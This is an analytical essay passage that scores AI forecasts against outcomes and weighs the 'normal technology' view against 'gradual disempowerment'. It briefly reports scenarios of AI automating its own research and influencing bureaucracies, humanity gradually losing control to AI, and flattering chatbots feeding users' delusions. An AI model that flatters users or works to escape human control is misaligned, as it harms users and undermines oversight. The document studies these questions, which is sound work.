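In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published a longer scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In it, an imaginary company's AI automates coding, then AI research, and becomes superhuman during 2027. They call the scenario their best guess and say their goal is predictive accuracy. They later added that 2027 was only their single most likely year for superhuman AI. Their median estimates were somewhat later because they found a long delay more plausible than a very early arrival.

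Two of the team marked the claims about 2025 in Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They estimated how fast the world was moving through the story, so that a score of 1 would mean that events were exactly on schedule:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the scenario had scores rising from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The best system reached 74.5 per cent, about a fifth of the expected gain.
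- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- The leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June.

They put the pace at about 65 per cent, then raised this to about 75 per cent in July 2026. Averaging all 15 predictions individually, instead of by category, would have given 75 per cent at the start, but they rejected that method because seven of the 15 were about computing power. The different weighting would therefore have raised the estimate as much as five months of new data did.

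They also judged most of the descriptive claims to be on pace. AI agents appeared in 2025, were unreliable and struggled to attract ordinary users, while coding agents spread quickly among programmers. One mistake was that the scenario gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months over its competitors, when the real lead was two months at most.

These forecasts looked a few months ahead and were graded by the people who made them. Nearly all of them concern AI models and AI companies. The claims about the rest of society start in 2026. In the scenario, by the end of that year the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, the stock market has risen 30 per cent in twelve months, and 10,000 people have protested against AI in Washington. Payroll records already give some support to the first claim, and the other two will be easy to check in January 2027.

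Assessments of the scenario's technical predictions have also changed. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought AI was speeding up AI research by less than the scenario predicted. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, based on new estimates by the evaluator METR, that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

### Benjamin Todd's scoring

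In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters, the people with the best records in tournaments like Tetlock's, had expected far too little, as had the public. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

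Some of the forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Todd joined in August 2025.

| Question | Kind | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Capability | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Capability | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
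| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Capability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Adoption | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Adoption | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP or employment | Economic | None by now (Todd and most others) | None |

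Forecasters have underestimated AI's capabilities most. They also underestimated its adoption, but by much less, and they were roughly right about the economy, which has carried on as usual. In the older record, forecasters were too optimistic about both technology and institutions, especially institutions. Both records show that a forecast about a technology is a poor guide to the social change that will follow.

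Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median date. *2025 in AI predictions* records an error in the other direction by Aidan McLau, an AI researcher who gave a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The solution came about nine months after that year ended.

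Todd selected the questions, and most have numerical answers, which makes them easier to score but favours test results over changes in organisations. Many of the forecasts also depend on the same underlying trend, so there are fewer independent tests than forecasts. Todd says he went wrong by placing his numbers halfway between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the older, slower one. Extending the faster trend would have been more accurate than nearly everyone's forecasts.

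Scorers who collect famous predictions report worse results. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows eleven of the most prominent, five of which it had settled by September. The only correct one was about capability, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses included Hinton's remark, a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90 per cent of code in 2025, and one by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Altman had written only that this "may" happen, so a stricter scorer would have left it out. Amodei was wrong largely about timing, at least inside the leading AI companies, where AI wrote most of the code a year later.

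The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, scores its own forecasts a year after making them. Of the latest ten, two were hits, five were partial hits and three were misses, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The report's editors count a forecast as a hit only if every condition in it comes true. These proportions are close to those for Japan's foresight surveys after twenty years, though with ten forecasts the resemblance may be a coincidence.

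### Output, productivity and jobs

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate that data centre construction had so far raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the accompanying stock market boom raises the estimate to about 0.6 per cent. These figures cover the effect of spending money on AI. They exclude any gain from using AI at work, and Furman calls the signs of such a gain "debatable and not large".

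Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that AI would not be raising GDP growth by 2026. He was about right if he meant productivity, but slightly wrong if spending on data centres counts.

A small change in national productivity can hide large changes in some firms. According to 冯, Furman estimated in July that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity since 2019, and divided firms into three groups. Perhaps a tenth have worked out how to use AI and gained a lot. Most hardly use it. Others are temporarily less productive because they have hired people to experiment with AI, without much result so far. As an invented example, suppose a tenth of the workforce becomes 10 per cent more productive and another tenth becomes 5 per cent less productive. National productivity rises by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per cent.

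In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They describe the effects on employment as small and somewhat mixed, and attribute the recent improvement in productivity mainly to causes that predate generative AI.

The clearest signs of change are among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of people and found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by 20 per cent between late 2022 and September 2025, with a similar pattern in customer service. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6 per cent in early 2026, 1.6 points higher than three years earlier. Interest rates rose over the same period, and Mihov argues that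 technology companies were cutting staff after hiring too many people in the pandemic. That could explain some of the fall among developers, but it is a weaker explanation for customer service.

### Call centres

Altman has also said that AI would leave customer support jobs "totally gone". Sellers contrasts this with continued growth in the Philippines' outsourcing industry (*AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, 2026). The industry employed about 1.9 million people there in 2025 (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry*, 2026).

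Worldwide, however, the number of call centre workers is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. The number has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest, and had not done so at any point from 2009 until then. In middle-income countries, call centre employment moved in line with other office jobs before ChatGPT, but only the other jobs have kept growing since.

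Philippine growth is compatible with a global decline because the Philippine figure covers all kinds of outsourced office work, not just call centres, and the global decline began in rich countries, whose companies may still be sending work abroad. But Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* reports rapid growth in overseas call centres specifically, which is harder to reconcile with Revelio's data on middle-income countries.

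Even on Revelio's figures, Altman's forecast is far from coming true. The workforce fell 5.3 per cent in about two and a half years, or roughly 2 per cent a year, and at that rate it would take more than thirty years to halve. The decline is accelerating, so halving may take much less time. The small average fall is also a misleading guide to what individual workers face. Among workers in middle-income countries who move to another job, only 10.8 per cent reach better-paid technical and customer success roles, while half end up in other service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

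### Forecasts that are not yet due

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. The payroll data point in the direction he described, but a 20 per cent fall in one of the most exposed occupations is much less than the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs, and Furman says the American economy is at full employment. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson expects the effect on young workers to persist (Lichtenberg 2026, *‘It’s not going away’*).

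Amodei's warning was also a call for governments to act. If they respond with retraining or new taxes and unemployment stays low, evaluators won't be able to tell whether his forecast was wrong or the policies worked.

| Forecast | Made by | When it can be judged |
|---|---|---|
| 12% of work tasks done with AI's help | Todd, 2025 | 2027 |
| US recession, then unemployment above 10% | Citrini Research, 2026 | Mid-2027, then 2028 |
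| AI that can automate all office work (35–65% probability) | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 1 January 2028 |
| US government starts a formal project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024 | End of 2028 |
| Half of entry-level office jobs gone, unemployment at 10–20% | Amodei, May 2025 | May 2030 |
| AGI arrives in 2027 | State of AI Report, October 2026 | Unclear, because the report has no definition of AGI |

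The recession forecast comes from a story by the investment research firm Citrini Research, which Euronews (2026) summarises. In the story, office workers lose their jobs to AI agents and take lower-paid ones, which pushes down wages in those jobs too, and households stop spending. The firm labelled this a scenario rather than a prediction, but it includes dates and numbers that evaluators will be able to compare with events. Aschenbrenner forecast a government AI project in his essay series "Situational Awareness". *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* treats this forecast as unresolved, noting that national security agencies are more involved in AI than before but that no such project exists.

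The forecast about automating all office work is a claim about what AI will be able to do, so it could come true in 2027 while most offices look much as they do now.

### Is institutional change slow, or has it only just begun?

People took up AI quickly, which has strengthened the case that institutions are slow to change. Employees and students started using chatbots faster than almost anyone forecast, so lack of access can't explain why firms and hospitals have changed so little. Radiology has had suitable products for most of a decade, and demand for radiologists rose. Licensing, legal liability, purchasing rules or an employee's right to refuse often limit change, and a better model removes none of these. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) defend a general version of this view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

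One reason to think change has only begun is that earlier technologies had large effects only after a slow start. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, describes factories built around one large engine that drove every machine through belts. Electric motors made a better layout possible, but manufacturers had to redesign their buildings to benefit, and the large gains came only after about 1914 to 1917, more than thirty years after the first public power stations. The firms that Furman describes as losing productivity while they experiment may be at the same stage. Agents that can work alone for hours are also very new, and most of the payroll records that economists have analysed predate them.

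Sceptics have judged too early before. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, points out that a productivity boom driven by information technology was already under way at the time.

The early figures can't settle how accurate the forecasts are, because a change that will stop at a low level can at first look the same as one that will spread almost everywhere. Suppose 1 per cent of firms have reorganised around AI, and the number that have reorganised, divided by the number that eventually will but haven't yet, doubles each year. The table gives the share of all firms that have reorganised if the eventual total is 10 per cent, and if it is 90 per cent.

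| Years from now | Eventual total 10% | Eventual total 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| 6 | 8.8% | 37.7% |
| 10 | 9.9% | 82.8% |

After two years the two paths differ by less than one percentage point, which a survey of firms could easily miss, but after six years the difference is obvious. The doubling rate is hypothetical, and a slower one would keep the paths close together for longer.

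Radiology is the best evidence that institutions adopt AI slowly because it has the longest record, but for most of those ten years the software could do only single tasks, so it shows little about how hospitals would respond to a system that could do nearly all of a radiologist's work. Electricity is the best evidence that a surge can follow a long delay, but it took more than thirty years, so it gives no support to forecasts with a five-year deadline like Amodei's. For those to come true, AI would have to spread through organisations much faster than electric motors did. It might, most plausibly because sufficiently capable AI could do much of the redesigning of organisations itself, though managers would still have to let it.

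## How should a forecast about AI and institutions be judged today?

Most AI forecasts scored so far concern a single benchmark, company or profession. Two widely read accounts from 2025 cover institutions in general and disagree about how AI will affect them.

### Slow absorption or gradual disempowerment

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades. They distinguish four stages: inventing a method, turning it into products, early use by individuals, and the slower adaptation of organisations and laws. They argue that each stage has its own speed limits, so a hospital's rules don't change just because a better model is released. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and to spend a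 growing share of their work controlling AI.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also assume gradual progress but expect a far worse result. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but largely because these systems need human work, taxes and cooperation. States that needed soldiers and skilled workers had a reason to educate them and extend their political rights. If AI can supply what people now supply, states will have less reason to serve them.

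This can happen without any AI rebelling. Firms and governments hand over work to AI because their rivals do, and attempts to fix one system can weaken another. For example, a state that taxes AI profits to support unemployed citizens no longer needs taxes from those citizens, who depend on it entirely. In the milder version, people stay rich but lose influence. In the severe one, they can no longer get land, energy and food, which Kulveit and colleagues think could lead to extinction. David Duvenaud, a co-author, said in an interview recorded in August 2025 that the danger remains even if every AI does exactly what people tell it.

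The two accounts could look equally accurate for years, because they differ over how an institution would behave once it can run without most of its people.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have committed themselves to

| Claim | What they expect | When anyone can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI keeps improving, but does not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading others to act against their own interests | Now, by experiment |
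| Adoption | AI spreads slowly through tasks where errors have serious consequences | Every year, given a definition of use |
| Institutional | People and organisations stay in control | Only with an agreed measure of control |
| Timing | Decades. In early 2029 the world looks much as it did in 2025, and people still outperform AI in many jobs 50 years from now | 2029 and 2075 |

The dates come from Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a late-2025 statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three people who wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. Both groups also expected that AI would not be able to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, the Navier–Stokes solution of September 2026 proved them wrong within a year.

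Past cases better support the adoption and timing claims. Telework, electronic payment and online courses all spread far more slowly than the technology allowed. But predictions of continuity have not been safer than predictions of change. "Decades" is also a loose forecast, since a transformation in either 2045 or 2060 would fit it.

In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if anyone develops and deploys "strong AGI" within a decade, meaning by late 2035. The signatories define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. A scorer would still need a test for it, because Narayanan and Kapoor have argued elsewhere that people won't necessarily know whether someone has built it.

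The adoption claim also needs a definition. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the "AI 2027" team, holds that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, not cautious hospitals. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that access and occasional use are not diffusion. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The surveys asked different questions of different doctors, so both figures may be right. A forecast that "most doctors will use AI" could therefore be right by one survey and wrong by the other.

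Narayanan and Kapoor describe the core of their thesis as a causal framework rather than any specific effect, and write that a new breakthrough should not make readers more sceptical of it. That is consistent, since the thesis is about adoption, but it leaves a scorer less to check. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, adds that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI. The 2025 guide is more helpful because in it the two concede that they are more likely to be wrong if that happens. A scorer should therefore count a discontinuity against them rather than accept it as an excuse.

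Their emphasis has also shifted. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "turbulent period" and institutions that need serious reform. This is compatible with the original essay, which compared AI to electricity from the start, but anyone scoring the forecast should use the April 2025 wording.

### What Kulveit and colleagues have committed themselves to

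| Claim | What they expect | When anyone can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI matches or outperforms people in nearly all cognitive work, possibly without any sudden jump | When it happens, given an agreed test |
| Adoption | Competition pushes firms, states and individuals to hand work and decisions to AI | Every year, from economic and legal data |
| Institutional | Institutions that need people less serve them less, until people can't reverse the change | The first part by comparing countries, the second perhaps never |
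| Timing | No date | Not as written |

The account by Kulveit and colleagues cannot be scored for now because it gives no date. Their survey of related work quotes a dated forecast, but it is Andrew Critch's. He gives a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control after AGI arrives and dies out as a result, and he puts most of that probability between 2030 and 2040.

They do propose measurements that could turn the account into dated forecasts: the share of income that goes to labour, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the complexity of legislation, and AI's role in legal processes. By their figures, labour's share of American GDP has stayed around 60 per cent for more than a century. Someone could forecast that this share will fall below 50 per cent by 2040. The forecast would have to name the data series, because measures that count only employees' pay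 give lower figures. Even if the forecast came true, it would support only the adoption claim, since governments might go on serving people who no longer earned much.

The closest precedent is the "Triple Revolution" memorandum of 1964, whose warning did not come true because people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines automated narrow tasks, whereas AI may also do the new work that people would move to. If they are right, the failed 1964 warning is good evidence only until AI can do that new work, and weak evidence afterward.

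The institutional claim relies on "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and so need their taxpayers less. The evidence on these states is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found that oil income holds back democracy, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when the state needs its taxpayers less, at least when the people running those institutions are still citizens.

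The decline of the aristocracy during industrialisation also supports the account in one respect. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's announcement of the paper, uses it as an example of how groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and points out that people generally don't regard this as bad. Kulveit and colleagues, citing an essay by Millidge, use it as evidence that owning capital doesn't protect a group's power when technology changes quickly. Both sides agree that the landowners lost influence but disagree about whether such a loss is bad. The loss was also slow, as the House of Lords kept its veto over legislation until 1911, more than a century after industrialisation began.

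Two further objections concern the account's assumptions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) says that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long halt in AI progress would therefore leave the account untested rather than refuted. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* contains the objection that the framework depends on institutions serving people well enough today. Kulveit and colleagues call institutions only "fairly aligned" with what people want, and say they don't mean that institutions satisfy everyone. Their reply is reasonable, but a scorer can't measure a decline without first measuring how well institutions serve people now.

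### One forecast, worked through

Neither account includes a forecast about a particular institution with a date, so take the earlier example of software that decides small money claims by 2035. A version that anyone could judge might read:

*In 2035, software will make the binding first decision in more than half of the contested small claims that reach a decision in the county courts of England and Wales, and no judge or official will approve the decision before it takes effect.*

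"Contested" matters because defendants ignore most money claims there, and the court then enters judgment without weighing the case. "More than half" excludes a pilot scheme, and the last clause excludes cases where a judge signs a draft written by software. If the Ministry of Justice publishes no count of software decisions, the scorer can check the court rules, and if these don't allow such decisions, the forecast is wrong. This care is worthwhile because people have misreported a similar change. In 2019 Wired reported that Estonia was planning an AI judge for small claims, and in 2022 the Estonian justice ministry said it had no such project.

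The next step is to choose a reference class, the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new one. Narayanan and Kapoor chose general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Critics such as oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, dispute that choice. Every case belongs to many classes, and no fact determines which is right. The calculation below starts with the past forecasts that most resemble the one being judged.

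1. **Reference class.** The class is the ten assumptions about institutions in 2025 from Hines and his co-authors. Eight could be judged, and all eight failed.
2. **Starting rate.** Eight failures don't prove that success is impossible. A common correction, the rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure: (0 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 10 per cent.
3. **Horizon.** Those assumptions had 28 years to come true and this forecast has nine. If the chance is the same every year, it falls to 1 − 0.9^(9/28) = 3.3 per cent.
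4. **This case.** The odds are 0.033 / 0.967 = 0.034. Suppose that AI able to read evidence and write reasoned decisions triples them, and that the strict wording halves them. The result is 0.034 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.052, or a probability of 0.052 / 1.052 = 4.9 per cent.

The two multipliers in the last step are guesses. The table keeps them fixed and changes only the reference class.

| Reference class | Share that came true | Converted to nine years | After the same adjustments |
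|---|---|---|---|
| Hines's assumptions about institutions | 0 of 8, corrected to 10% over 28 years | 3% | 5% |
| Topics in Japan's fifth survey, full realisation only | 10% over about 20 years | 5% | 7% |
| Science-fiction writers' predictions about the economy and culture | 35% over 30 years or more | 12% | 17% |
| Forecasts that AI would replace a profession's main judgement (Hinton on radiology) | 0 of 1, corrected to 33% over ten years | 31% | 40% |
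| Technology forecasts up to ten years ahead, from Fye and colleagues | 38% | 38% | 48% |

The estimate ranges from one chance in twenty to almost even odds depending on the reference class, without any new information about courts, but the classes are not equally good. The last covers technical events that seldom needed a legislature's consent. The radiology class has one member, and the correction gives 33 per cent to anything tried once without success, so that figure reflects ignorance more than evidence. The first class is the most similar, but it is tiny and not a random sample. The Japanese topics are numerous, though most concern technology.

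A careful forecaster would also adjust each class differently, cutting the technology rate further because Parliament and the judges have to agree, which would narrow the spread. An estimate between 5 and 17 per cent seems defensible, with more weight on the lower end. Someone who starts from Hines's class and believes the change is more likely than not must think the features of this case multiply the odds by about 29.

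The conversion to nine years is another weak point because it assumes, for simplicity, that the chance is the same every year. If AI improves quickly, most of the probability belongs in the last few years before the deadline.

### Does the old record apply to AI?

The argument for applying it is that the obstacles that delayed earlier changes lie outside the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. They also observe that earlier software has already captured many of the easy gains, so AI often speeds up steps that were not holding a process back. Even if AI finds drugs faster, clinical trials still take years. In law, competition can cancel out the gains, since both sides can use AI to write more.

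Use of generative AI has so far been broad but shallow. The original essay cites a finding that 40 per cent of American adults had used it by August 2024, but that it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the historian of technology Vinsel (2026) describes people as taking it up "in the most normal way imaginable". Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, doubt that even artificial general intelligence would bring a truly post-human bureaucracy.

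The best reason to doubt that the past record is a good guide to AI is that AI, unlike the earlier technologies, may be able to do an institution's own work. Many past forecasts failed when staff had both a motive and the power to refuse. Teachers could ignore Edison's films because a projector couldn't run a class. If software could teach, mark and keep order, teachers' reluctance would matter much less to whoever pays for the school. This argument applies less to judges, whose power comes from law as well as from their usefulness. Replacing them takes legislation, while a company can decide on its own to replace its clerks.

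AI might also speed up its own adoption. The AI Futures Project points out that AI companies are lightly regulated and use their newest models at once, so the usual delays hardly affect them. It expects them to automate their own research and then use the resulting systems to remove other obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Kapoor and colleagues tested part of this by giving frontier agents open-ended AI research to do, and expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. This is useful evidence about the agents of 2026 but weak evidence about those of 2030, because predictions that AI would stay below some level have often been wrong. There is no evidence either way on whether AI could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape.

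Surprises about AI capabilities alone don't show that the past record no longer applies, since forecasters were still roughly right about employment. But delays in adoption protect institutions only from changes that need their cooperation. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. A forecast that AI-assisted attacks will disrupt hospitals therefore shouldn't base its timing on the history of telework.

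The record of past forecasts is probably the best guide to courts, licensing bodies and state schools, which can refuse a change and rarely lose their users to a rival. It is a weaker guide to firms whose customers can leave, as newspapers' customers did. Kulveit and colleagues would add that states have rivals too, and may automate their armies and administrations for fear of falling behind.

The two camps' joint statement suggests a way to combine the arguments. Its signatories agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI deployed in the near future would not. If s is the probability of strong AGI early enough to affect the courts by 2035, then

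P(change) = s × P(change given strong AGI) + (1 − s) × P(change without it)

Take 5 per cent as the chance without strong AGI and, as an invented figure, 40 per cent with it.

| Probability of strong AGI in time | Probability that the court forecast comes true |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8.5% |
| 50% | 22.5% |
| 90% | 36.5% |

On these figures, even someone nearly certain of strong AGI should give this forecast little more than a one-in-three chance, because Parliament would have to let software judge cases. To justify a much higher estimate, they would have to argue that strong AGI makes legislators more willing to allow this, which is a claim about politics.

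### What the record leaves out

Every evaluation in the record starts from a list of forecasts, so it can show how often the predicted changes happened but not how many changes the forecasters missed. Suppose the courts changed in 20 important ways, including three of the ten that forecasters had predicted. The forecasters' hit rate would be 30 per cent, but they would have foreseen only 15 per cent of the changes. Hardly anyone has calculated the second figure, because it requires a complete list of changes compiled without looking at the forecasts.

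A low probability for the small-claims forecast therefore doesn't imply that courts will stay the same. AI has already had effects that few people predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the spread of AI companions and the delusions that some users develop with flattering chatbots. They also note that the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened by September 2025.

The record also contains no permanent loss of human control, and could not, because nobody would be able to score a forecast after one. Historical frequencies are weak evidence about an outcome whose main condition, machines that can replace people in nearly every role, has never existed. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about institutions' dependence on people, arguing that its importance is hard to recognise "because we have never seen its absence".
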